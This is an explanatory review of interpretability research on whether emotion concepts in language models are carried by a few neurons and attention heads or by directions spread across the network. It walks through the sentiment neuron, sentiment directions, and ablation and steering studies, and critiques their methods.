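# Is Emotion in Language Models Localized in a Few Neurons and Attention Heads or Spread Across the Network?

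## What does it mean to find emotion in a few neurons or along a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models can name the emotion in a passage and write in an angry or cheerful tone on request. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have looked for the parts responsible. Some reports trace the emotional tone of a text to a few units (neurons or attention heads). Others find that emotion corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, to which thousands of units may contribute. The difference matters when comparing models with humans or animals, because several theories treat an emotion as a state that changes processing throughout a system.

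In this literature, "emotion" means emotion concepts as they relate to text. The experiments measure what a network encodes and the text it produces, but they do not settle whether it feels anything.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that appears in much of this research because it is easy to study, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus all the updates so far. Elhage and colleagues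 describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and information in it persists unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. In a sentence that ends "Jack feels very", a head at "very" can copy information from an earlier word such as "hates" and add a transformed version of it to the stream at "very". Heads in the same layer operate independently, and their outputs add up. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small.

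*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to split the block's output into single-neuron parts. Each neuron j has a fixed write vector w_j and an activation g_j that depends on the input, and it adds g_j w_j to the stream. Many write vectors have a recognizable meaning. When graduate students inspected the vocabulary items that GPT-2's write vectors promote most, about 37% of those items fitted some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

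But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives this as one reason researchers have increasingly turned from single neurons to directions in activation space. A simple way to find a direction for an emotion such as happiness is to run the model on happy texts and on other texts, average the residual stream over each set, and subtract the average for the other texts from the average for the happy ones. Scaling the result to length one gives a unit vector v. The emotion score of a new text at a given layer and position is the projection of the residual stream h onto v, h · v.

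An emotion direction normally has non-zero entries in most of the stream's coordinates, but this has little to do with emotion. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behavior, so no single coordinate is special. Individual neurons are special, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. A direction that mixes all 768 coordinates may still get nearly all its input from a handful of neurons.

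### How much one neuron adds to an emotion score

Because the stream is a sum, the score is a sum as well:

h · v = (token vector · v) + (sum of all head outputs · v) + (sum over neurons of g_j (w_j · v))

This ignores constant bias terms. The last part gives each neuron's contribution, g_j (w_j · v), which is its activation times how far its write vector points along the emotion direction. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks neurons by this quantity to search for emotion circuits.

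Consider a toy stream with two coordinates, a happiness direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and three neurons:

| Neuron | Activation g | Write vector w | w · v | Contribution g (w · v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5.0 | (−4, 3) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.3 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Together the neurons add 0.7 to the happiness score. Neuron B is ten times as active as neuron A but adds nothing, because its write vector is perpendicular to v. If B were active only on happy text, a researcher who selects neurons by activity would label it a happiness neuron, yet silencing it would leave the score at 0.7. Silencing A would lower the score to −0.3, and silencing C would raise it to 1.0.

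If 700 neurons each contributed 0.001 in place of the three, the direction and the score would stay the same, but silencing any three neurons would change the score by less than half of one percent. Happiness would be localized by unit in the three-neuron network and distributed in the larger one, but a researcher who measured only the direction could not tell which network was which.

The formula counts only what a neuron adds directly to the stream, but neurons and heads in later layers may respond to that addition. A change in the score also may not change the words the model produces. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a running model to learn how a unit affects its behavior.

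### Four experimental tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as "angry", from the model's activations at a given layer, without intervening on the model. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A flexible probe can also pick up accidental patterns, so researchers train the same probe on random labels and see how much of the accuracy remains. Low accuracy is hard to interpret too, because a more flexible probe might have succeeded.

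Ablation means removing part of a model and measuring whether performance falls. Researchers set a neuron's or head's output to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and run the model again. To ablate a direction, they replace h with h − (h · v)v, which leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. If performance falls, and removing random units or directions does no comparable harm, the removed part was necessary for the task under those conditions. A null result is weaker evidence, because the model may normally use the part even if other parts carry the same information.

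Activation patching compares two runs of the model on matched prompts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher records a component's activation in the "great" run and inserts it into the "terrible" run. If the output moves toward the positive answer, the component carries information that later computation uses. Researchers often measure this shift as a change in the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for positive and negative next words. To patch a direction v, the researcher swaps only the value of h · v and leaves the rest of the vector h unchanged.

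Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the residual stream, or amplifies chosen units, and tests whether the text changes. A change shows that the intervention is sufficient to produce the effect, but the model may ordinarily produce it in another way. For example, Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the weights of ten neurons' write vectors. This doesn't show that those ten neurons determine how toxic the text is without intervention.

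"Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning. Barez and colleagues call a circuit (a connected set of components) sufficient for a behavior if the behavior persists when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a corrupted run. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behavior. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that a few units "implement" emotion without knowing which test they passed and how much of the effect they accounted for.

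### Localized by unit, by depth or by position

"Localized" has at least three meanings in this literature. A function is localized by unit if it depends on a small number of neurons or heads. It is localized by depth if it depends on a limited range of layers, even if many units in those layers take part. It is localized by token position if the relevant information is found at particular places in the text, such as the last word or a comma.

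None of these implies another. Thousands of neurons might contribute to an emotion score, all of them in layers 9 to 12 of a much deeper network. Or the score might depend on just two neurons in each layer, a tiny fraction of the network spread across its full depth. Ablating whole layers cannot show whether a layer contains two important neurons or two thousand.

Experiments also differ in whether they test recognition, which means naming the emotion in a given text, or expression, which means producing text in an emotional tone. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies of emotion in language models had examined recognition and left the production of emotional text unexplained. A model might use different units for the two tasks, so a neuron that matters little when a model labels a sad passage could still matter when it writes one.

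### The sentiment neuron

Researchers now study whether few or many units represent emotion in transformer models, but the question is older than transformers. It arose with sentiment, the scale from negative to positive, which is simpler than emotion and for which researchers already had large sets of labeled reviews.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one byte at a time and after each byte updated a single internal state of 4,096 units. It had no residual stream or attention heads. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the final state to see whether it could tell positive reviews from negative ones.

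Radford and colleagues trained the classifier with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units. Over a set of IMDB movie reviews, the values of one unit formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that this unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment.

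They also tested the unit during generation. Holding it at 1 produced mostly favorable reviews, and holding it at −1 produced complaints. The control was imperfect, as one review generated at −1 opens with "Great little item". Still, changing this single unit steered the sentiment of the generated text, so the unit was involved in expressing sentiment as well as recognizing it.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ran the missing experiment, which was to remove the sentiment neuron. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, they trained sentiment classifiers on all of the published network's units, on all units except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. They used three sets of short reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Rotten Tomatoes and customer reviews) and the longer IMDB reviews.

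| Units available to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose slightly, so the other 4,095 units together held about as much information about sentiment as the whole network. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of the sets did better than the sentiment neuron. The original inference was mistaken because one unit can do nearly as well as all 4,096 even when the others also hold a lot of information about sentiment.

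In their re-analysis, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input and trained a new classifier, but the neuron was still active in the network when the remaining units computed their values. The result shows that information about sentiment was redundant, but not whether the network could still have written a positive review without the neuron. The neuron was also unusually informative. When the researchers removed units from the classifier in order of weight, about 100 had to remain for it to match the accuracy of the sentiment neuron alone.

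The classifiers also relied heavily on the last words of a text, because they used the network's state at the end. Appending "Wonderful" to every Stanford review cut accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole review was still 89.13% accurate on the altered reviews.

### The sentiment direction

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied sentiment as a direction in the residual stream of transformers, in particular GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models built for research. A revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), reproduced findings in other model families. The researchers ran the models on short template reviews containing words such as "incredible" or "horrible", then derived a sentiment direction from the activations by several methods,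 from simple clustering to optimizing for the direction with the greatest effect under patching. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods in the 2023 version gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Random directions scored about 0.02 or less. The sentiment directions were not sparse, which is expected because the residual stream has no privileged coordinates.

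Patching showed that the models use this direction. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, swapping only the value along the optimized direction in a single layer reversed the model's answer on every template review and on 53.5% of real phrases from the Stanford reviews. A random direction reversed 0.6% of the real phrases. The method used to find the direction also mattered, since a direction found by clustering reversed only 14.8%. Directions found on templates transferred best to real phrases near the middle of the network.

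Tigges and colleagues tested the effect of removing the sentiment direction from a larger Pythia model, using Stanford reviews that the model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. When they removed the direction at every token in every layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Much of the model's ability to recognize sentiment depended on one direction out of thousands.

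Removing the direction at the commas alone reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full effect. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had stored the sentiment of the preceding words there and used it later, which the researchers call summarization. Summarization became more important when the model had to use the sentiment farther from where it was stated. The researchers tested this with short stories about people who love or hate parties, inserting irrelevant text between the statement of preference and the question about the person's mood. With 22 extra tokens, the periods had 1.15 times as much influence on the answer as the phrases they closed.

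The same work also contains evidence for localization by unit. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, Tigges and colleagues traced the template task to a circuit of nine. Some of these heads take sentiment from the adjective and verb and add it at a later word, "movie". Others carry it to the end of the prompt, either from "movie" or straight from the adjective and verb. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb reversed 97% of the model's answers, and patching it there along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3%. Both descriptions therefore apply to this task, since a small set of heads moves the information and much of it is encoded along a direction spread over the whole stream. But the task was very simple, and the researchers suspect they missed some of the circuitry.

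Their evidence on neurons is more tentative. They compared the write vectors of GPT-2 small's neurons with the sentiment direction and found a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few neurons aligning far more closely than the rest. One of these neurons is active on "hesitate" in phrases like "would not hesitate", where negation makes a negative word part of a favorable statement. The comparison covers only the w_j · v part of the contribution formula, and a well-aligned neuron that is seldom active still adds little over a large body of text. The researchers also call their examples anecdotal.

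Researchers are still studying how much of sentiment one direction captures. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events in four tones and for four kinds of reader, then ran the 3,536 texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. For each pair, they subtracted the model's representation of the negative text from that of the positive one. Averaged over many pairs, the differences pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and kind of reader, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. This shared direction accounted for much less of the difference in individual pairs, where removing it left 83% to 91% of the difference's length.

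Part of what remained may have no bearing on sentiment, because length doesn't measure influence and two versions of an event differ in wording as well as sentiment. But the remainder had structure that matched the tone of the text. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the tone components of this remainder, the steered text matched the target tone better in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept their intended sentiment.

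## Does silencing a few neurons and attention heads remove emotional expression?

Wang and colleagues make the most direct claim that emotional expression is localized. They concluded that a small set of neurons and attention heads is both necessary and sufficient for it in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Silencing those units lowered the emotion score, but the researchers didn't test whether the text lost its emotional tone. Their figures for Qwen also point to thousands of neurons rather than a few.

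### Finding an emotion direction

Wang and colleagues needed texts that a model could answer in any emotion. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write 20 neutral first-person scenarios in each of eight everyday domains, such as work, health and travel. It then wrote a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome for each scenario, for 480 texts in total. They told GPT-4o-mini not to use words like "happy" and "sad". In one text, the narrator organizes a brainstorming session and the team's ideas lead to a successful product launch.

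Llama received each text six times, each time with an instruction to reply in a different emotion, such as "Always reply in anger". The other five emotions were sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. The model therefore had to respond angrily even to the successful launch. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the requested emotion, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. About 99% of the replies matched, both for these texts and for a second set of 480 that the researchers generated in the same way and kept for testing.

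For each successful reply, they took readings of the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one after each attention block and one after each MLP. From each reading they subtracted the mean of the six readings for the same text, which removed most of what the scenario contributed. They then averaged the remainders over all texts and centered and rescaled the results to get one direction per emotion at each of 56 points in the 28-layer network. From layer 9 onward, the readings for different emotions formed separate clusters. By layer 12, anger lay close to disgust and sadness close to fear.

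To check the directions, the researchers removed the emotion instruction and added a direction to the stream in layers 11 to 20. The replies to the test texts then expressed the intended emotion 91.22% of the time. Happiness was the easiest to induce, at 99.58%, and surprise the hardest, at 67.71%.

The instruction names the emotion, and nothing else differs between the six runs, although the 480 texts contain no emotion words. Keeman (2026) argues in *Whether, Not Which* that studies across the field have this problem and cannot separate a response to emotional meaning from a response to words such as "devastated". The steering result partly answers this objection, because a direction that only recorded the presence of the word "anger" would be unlikely to make the model write angrily. But the direction may still represent a request for an angry style rather than something that also arises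 when the model reads about an injustice. Keeman tested recognition with vignettes that convey emotion through events alone. Probes still separated emotional from neutral text almost perfectly, and their scores for telling eight emotions apart fell by 1% to 7%.

### Ranking the units and silencing them

Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in every layer by their average contribution to the emotion score. For attention heads, they ablated each head in turn by setting its output to zero, then measured how far the emotion score fell just after that layer's attention block.

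They then silenced the top-ranked units in all layers at once while the model processed the test texts with the emotion instruction. "Two neurons per layer" therefore means 56 neurons in total. They measured the emotion score at the last token of the prompt, summed over the layers.

In Llama, the summed score dropped steeply when the researchers silenced two and then four neurons per layer. It soon leveled off and stayed nearly flat up to 128 per layer. Silencing attention heads, up to eight per layer, produced a similar curve. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect on average across ten random draws.

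The reverse experiment started without an emotion instruction. For each neuron, the researchers had subtracted its average activation across all six emotions from its average under one emotion. They added this difference to the activations of the top-ranked neurons, and did the equivalent for heads. The score rose steeply with the first few neurons or heads and then leveled off.

### Driving a whole circuit

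To combine units from different layers into a circuit, Wang and colleagues first estimated how much each attention block and each MLP influences the model's final residual stream. They nudged the residual stream after one block along the emotion direction at that point, then measured how far the final residual stream moved along a fixed reference direction. This reference was the average of the emotion directions in layers 21 to 25, which are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.90.

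Each emotion's circuit contained 560 units, an average of ten per block. Every block received a minimum number, and the rest were distributed in proportion to each block's influence. The researchers added the activation differences to all the units in a circuit, without asking for an emotion in the prompt. The replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 98.96% when the researchers asked for it in the prompt instead. Surprise rose to 100%, and the lowest rate was 97.50%, for anger after negative events.

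This is strong evidence that driving these units can produce emotional text in Llama. The comparison with steering is less informative because the circuit acted in all 28 layers and steering acted in ten. Wang and colleagues also did not evaluate text produced using randomly chosen circuits of the same size.

How small the circuit is depends on whether one counts neurons or attention heads. Each layer of Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons and 24 attention heads, so ten neurons are about 0.1% of a layer's neurons, but ten heads are more than 40% of its heads. If the selected heads were spread evenly, with ten in each layer, each circuit would include 280 of the model's 672 heads.

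On average, the circuits for different emotions had a neuron overlap of 0.056 and a head overlap of 0.454. Wang and colleagues infer that neurons are specific to particular emotions while heads form shared pathways, which would be one possible route for global influence. But chance could explain much of the head overlap, since two random sets of ten heads out of 24 would have about four in common. The neuron overlap, though low, is well above chance, because two random sets of ten neurons out of 8,192 would almost never share one.

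Subtracting the mean across emotions, as the researchers did to build the directions, also reduces neuron overlap between the circuits. It makes the six vectors sum to roughly zero before rescaling, so a neuron whose write vector points toward anger must point away from at least one other emotion. Some separation between the circuits would therefore appear even if the neurons had no special role in emotion.

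### The results for Qwen

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and report the same pattern as in Llama, with a few units dominating. These are the changes in the summed emotion score for three of the six emotions:

| Neurons silenced per layer | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 | −71 | −200 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −171 | −131 | −255 | −0.4 |
| 16 | −397 | −287 | −406 | −1.3 |
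| 64 | −566 | −461 | −603 | −5 |
| 128 | −657 | −549 | −669 | −10 |
| 512 | −837 | −740 | −839 | −42 |

These scores keep falling as more neurons are silenced. For anger, each doubling from 64 to 512 neurons per layer lowered the score by about 90 more points. The top two neurons per layer account for only 12% of the fall at 512, and across the six emotions their share ranges from 10% to 24%. Silencing the top two lowered the anger score by about 50 points per neuron, compared with a third of a point per neuron for the last 256, but the weaker neurons have a large combined effect because there are so many of them.

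Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons per layer, so even 512 is less than 3% of them. The emotion score depends disproportionately on a minority of neurons, but silencing 512 in each of the 28 layers adds up to more than 14,000. The results also don't include the starting scores, so we can't tell what fraction of the anger score any of these ablations removed.

The case for a few decisive attention heads is weaker still:

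| Heads silenced per layer | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Surprise | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −119 | −62 | −79 | −153 | −129 |
| 2 | −225 | −171 | −151 | −220 | −171 |
| 4 | −326 | −309 | −241 | −321 | −210 |
| 8 | −544 | −502 | −434 | −517 | −323 |
| 10 | −479 | −459 | −375 | −470 | −358 |

Silencing one random head per layer lowered the score more than silencing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. From four heads per layer upward, silencing the top-ranked heads had the larger effect for every emotion, but at ten heads per layer it lowered the happiness score by only 17 points more than silencing random heads did. The effects also do not simply add up, since silencing nine heads lowered every emotion's score less than silencing eight did.

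Silencing random heads probably has such a large effect because it damages the model more generally. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 heads per layer, and information from the emotion instruction can reach the last token only through attention. Setting a head to zero also removes any other information it carries there. The ranking worked better when the researchers amplified heads. Amplifying the top head in each layer raised the anger score by 42 points, compared with 1 point for a random head.

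Qwen was also much harder to control. Even after Wang and colleagues doubled the strength of the circuit intervention, the model's replies expressed the intended emotion only 66.18% of the time, compared with about 92% when the researchers asked for the emotion. The intervention's success rate was 100% for disgust but 18.33% for anger. It also depended on the events in the prompt, with the sadness circuit producing sad replies to 95.62% of the negative outcomes but only 31.87% of the positive ones.

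### Emotion scores and emotional text

An emotion score can rise without the text becoming emotional. Adding an emotion direction to the residual stream raises the score at that point by definition. In Qwen, steering toward happiness and surprise worked more than 92% of the time, but steering toward anger produced angry replies in 0.60% of cases, and steering toward fear produced no fearful replies.

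Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to safety training that makes the model resist negative emotions. This is possible, but the same model replied angrily 95.83% of the time when they asked it to, so safety training would have to block the added direction but not the instruction. The chosen layers or steering strength may instead have suited Llama but not Qwen. Under either explanation, the emotion score does not reliably predict what the model writes.

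In the ablation experiments, the researchers measured only the emotion score. The October 2025 paper describes how they judged generated text after prompting, steering and driving the circuits, but not after silencing anything. The work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and in their lay summary on the conference site, Wang and colleagues also give text accuracy only for inducing emotions.

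*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) offers a more direct measure by testing emotion recognition. It silenced emotion features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model's activations, and counted how many of the model's correct emotion labels changed. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, silencing features in deeper layers generally changed more labels.

To test expression in the same way, researchers would keep the instruction "Always reply in anger", silence the top neurons and judge whether the replies are still angry. If silencing two neurons per layer made the replies neutral but still fluent, that would strongly support the localized account. If the replies stayed angry, the fall in the emotion score would have little to do with expression.

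### Why the score was bound to fall

The ranking of neurons and the measurement of the ablation both use the same direction. Let c₁ be the largest neuron contribution to the emotion score in a layer, c₂ the next largest, and so on. Silencing the top k neurons directly lowers that layer's score by

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k

Silencing the neurons that contribute most to any direction, even one chosen at random, lowers the score along that direction. The score also falls fastest at the start, because the neurons with the largest contributions are silenced first. So neither the fall nor its general shape shows that the neurons have anything to do with emotion.

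Qwen's curve is steeper than sorting alone would make it, however. If the contributions of 18,944 neurons followed a bell curve centered on zero, the top two would account for less than 1% of the combined contribution of the top 512. Their actual share is 10% to 24%, so contributions to the score are concentrated. It is not known whether this concentration is specific to emotion. If some neurons are much more active than others on all kinds of text, they would rank highly for many directions. Researchers could test this by running the same procedure on directions for unrelated properties, such as the topic of a text.

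The ranking can also place neurons that do not distinguish between emotions above neurons that do. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 for every requested emotion, and another has an activation of 1 when the request is for anger and 0 otherwise. If both neurons' write vectors have an alignment of 1 with the anger direction, the first contributes 4 to the anger score and the second contributes 1. The first therefore ranks higher, and silencing it lowers the score more, although its activation carries no information about anger. The amplification experiments avoid this problem because they add only the difference in activation between emotions, which is zero for the first neuron.

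Adding the scores across layers makes the drops look larger than they are. The residual stream is a running sum, so a contribution removed at an early layer is also missing from every later one. If the emotion direction were the same in all 28 layers, and silencing two neurons in each layer removed 1 point from that layer's contribution, the score would be 1 point lower after the first layer, 2 points lower after the second and 28 points lower after the last. These differences add up to 406 points, more than 14 times the change in the final state.

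The inflation in the real models is hard to calculate because early emotion directions differ from later ones, and later layers may restore or amplify what the ablation removed. But the directions are nearly parallel in the deeper layers, so repeated counting must be substantial there. Wang and colleagues assembled the circuits using a measure without this flaw, the movement of the final state along a single reference direction. Applying it to the ablations would have counted each change once.

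### What the controls still establish

The researchers ranked the neurons on 480 texts and silenced them on a separate test set. The score fell steeply there too, which shows that the same neurons contribute to it across many everyday situations and that the ranking did not just fit quirks of the original texts. The researchers describe the test set as out-of-domain, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets from the same templates, and the emotion instructions were identical. The result may not extend to longer conversations or to emotion the model expresses without being asked.

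The random controls show that silencing two arbitrary neurons per layer would not have the same effect. In Qwen, silencing the top two lowered the anger score by more than twice as much as silencing 512 random ones. But this comparison can make the score look more localized than it is. Some neurons raise the score and others lower it, so their effects tend to cancel in a random set. Thousands of neurons could each have a sizable effect while the average effect of a random set stayed close to zero.

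The text produced by driving the Llama circuits is the best evidence that the selected units can affect expression. But it shows sufficiency only in the weaker sense, because the rest of the network was working normally and could have done much of the processing. The researchers did not run the stricter test, which corrupts the rest of the network.

### Knocking out heads in vision-language models

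In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion circuits in models that take both images and text, mainly the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-4B. They collected images that each showed one clear emotion, including pictures of people, animals and anime characters, and used an AI image editor to make a neutral copy of each. They gave the model one of the two images with a neutral sentence, such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", and asked it to continue the story "with emotion". A happy image led to a story about relief and gratitude, and a sad one to a story about loneliness. Unlike in the Llama experiments, the prompt never named the emotion.

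Zhang and colleagues used 250 image pairs to find directions for anger, sadness, happiness and fear, and another 250 to study the mechanism. They patched activations at different token positions and measured how often the story expressed the target emotion. In layers 0 to 7, the largest gain came from patching the image tokens (15.0%). In layers 8 to 18, it came from patching the written prompt's tokens (16.2%), and from layer 19 onward, from patching the last token (17.3%). The researchers infer that the model gathers emotional information from the image into the text of the prompt, then uses it to write.

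To find the heads involved, they copied one head's activation at a time from the emotional run into the neutral run and measured how much closer this moved the attention output of a later layer to the emotion direction. The heads that influenced layer 19 mostly differed between emotions, although sadness, anger and fear had some in common. The heads that influenced the last layer were largely the same for all four emotions. This is better evidence for shared heads than the overlap figure from Llama, because it shows a change between two depths of the same model.

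The researchers ran knockout and recovery tests for anger. Masking the selected heads during the emotional run greatly reduced what they call emotional alignment, and restoring those heads in the neutral run brought it back. Masking or restoring the same number of random heads made little difference. The selected heads therefore clearly mattered more than random ones, unlike the top head per layer in Qwen2.5-7B. But the tests cover only one emotion. If alignment means similarity to the emotion direction, they are also circular in the same way as the neuron ablations, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that similarity.

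Zhang and colleagues did score generated answers when they amplified units. They strengthened the selected heads' attention to the image, or multiplied the activations of selected neurons by 1.5. The model then described the emotions of people in video frames from three benchmarks, each with its own accuracy measure:

| Units amplified | MER2023 | CMU-MOSI | OV-MERD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.92 | 51.65 | 40.42 |
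| Selected heads (top 10 per emotion) | 59.12 | 55.86 | 47.42 |
| Random heads | 56.35 | 53.77 | 41.93 |
| Selected neurons (top 30 per head) | 59.12 | 53.89 | 45.76 |
| Random neurons | 54.99 | 49.81 | 41.11 |

The selected units beat the random ones on every benchmark. But amplifying random heads produced about half of the gain on MER2023 and CMU-MOSI, so part of the improvement came from increasing attention to the image in almost any heads. Amplifying only the top 10 neurons per head, the smallest set, gave an MER2023 score of 53.14, slightly below the unmodified model's. These benchmarks measure emotion recognition, and the researchers amplified units rather than silencing them. The anger knockout is therefore Zhang and colleagues' closest test of whether emotional writing depends on a few units, and it involves attention heads but no neurons.

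## Do emotion neurons picked by other methods matter when they are silenced?

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they add to an emotion direction, then silenced them and measured activity along the same direction, which is circular. Other researchers avoid this by choosing neurons by how often they are active on emotional text or speech, silencing them, and counting how many emotion labels the model still gets right. Their results conflict. Silencing one set of neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut accuracy on disgust by 59 percentage points, while silencing a supposedly equivalent set in the same model raised that accuracy slightly.

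All of these experiments test recognition rather than expression.

### Choosing neurons by how often they fire

Researchers run the model on text labeled with each emotion and count the tokens on which a neuron fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. If neuron u fires on f(u,e) of the T(e) tokens labeled with emotion e, its firing rate for that emotion is

P(u,e) = f(u,e) / T(e)

A weak activation counts as much as a strong one. To measure how selective the neuron is, researchers divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates for all emotions, which gives shares q(u,e) that add up to 1. They then compute the entropy of the shares:

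H(u) = −Σ q(u,e) log q(u,e)

Entropy is low when one emotion accounts for most of the total and highest when all emotions have equal shares. With six emotions and natural logarithms, the maximum is log 6, or about 1.79.

Suppose a neuron fires on 10% of angry tokens and on 1% of the tokens for each of the other five emotions. The six rates add up to 15%, so anger's share is 10/15, or 0.667, and each other emotion's share is 0.067. Anger contributes 0.27 to the entropy and the other five emotions contribute 0.90, for a total of 1.17. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens for every emotion has six equal shares and the maximum entropy of 1.79.

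Because entropy depends only on shares, it takes no account of how often a neuron fires. A neuron that fired on one angry token in the whole dataset, and never again, would have an entropy of zero and come first in the ranking. Two other measures use the firing rates directly. The mean difference is the gap between a neuron's rate for one emotion and its average rate over all emotions. The contrast margin is the gap between its highest rate and its second-highest, and it counts only toward the emotion with the highest rate. The table adds a third neuron, which fires often but prefers angry text:

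| Neuron | Rate on angry tokens | Rate on each other emotion | Entropy | Mean difference for anger | Contrast margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, selective | 10% | 1% | 1.17 | 7.5 points | 9 points |
| Frequent, prefers anger | 80% | 40% | 1.75 | 33.3 points | 40 points |
| Unselective | 60% | 60% | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy makes the frequent neuron look almost as unselective as the last one, but the other two measures rank it as the best anger neuron of the three.

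None of these measures uses a neuron's write vector, so they can select a neuron that fires only on angry text but has no effect on whether the model answers "anger".

### Low-entropy neurons in two Llama models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, used entropy to select neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wanted dialogues that each contained a single emotion, which public collections often lack, so they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write short dialogues on 5,040 topics, instructing it to convey one of six emotions vividly. After three commercial models checked the labels, about 294,000 dialogues remained. The researchers used 95% of them to find neurons and 5% to test the effect of silencing them.

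They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, which is about 4,600 neurons in the 8B model. The sets for individual emotions ranged from 1,070 neurons for surprise to 1,882 for anger. The six sets have 9,069 members in total, so many neurons must belong to more than one set. The anger and disgust sets overlapped by 48%, while the happiness set overlapped with each of them by only 4% to 8%.

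Silencing the 1,598 disgust neurons, about 0.35% of the neurons in the 8B model, cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. But silencing the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and silencing the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, silencing the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%, while silencing the disgust neurons hardly changed accuracy on disgust.

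Lee and colleagues suggest that when accuracy holds, other neurons make up for the silenced ones, and they caution against concluding that the model has no neurons for that emotion. Such compensation is possible, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that the selected neurons never contributed much to the answer.

The errors help explain the large fall for disgust. With the disgust neurons silenced, the model mostly mislabeled disgust as anger and still rarely confused positive and negative emotions. The neurons therefore seem to have helped it separate disgust from a closely related emotion. This confusion may also explain why accuracy on anger rose when the anger neurons were silenced. Many of those neurons are also disgust neurons, so silencing them could make the model answer "anger" more often.

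Lee and colleagues report no control in which they silenced randomly chosen neurons. Their results for the other emotions partly make up for this. Silencing 1,320 happiness neurons barely affected how well the model labeled happiness, so losing that many low-entropy neurons evidently does not ruin its ability to label emotions. But without random sets, it is hard to judge the smaller effects, such as a fall of about 2% for anger in the 70B model.

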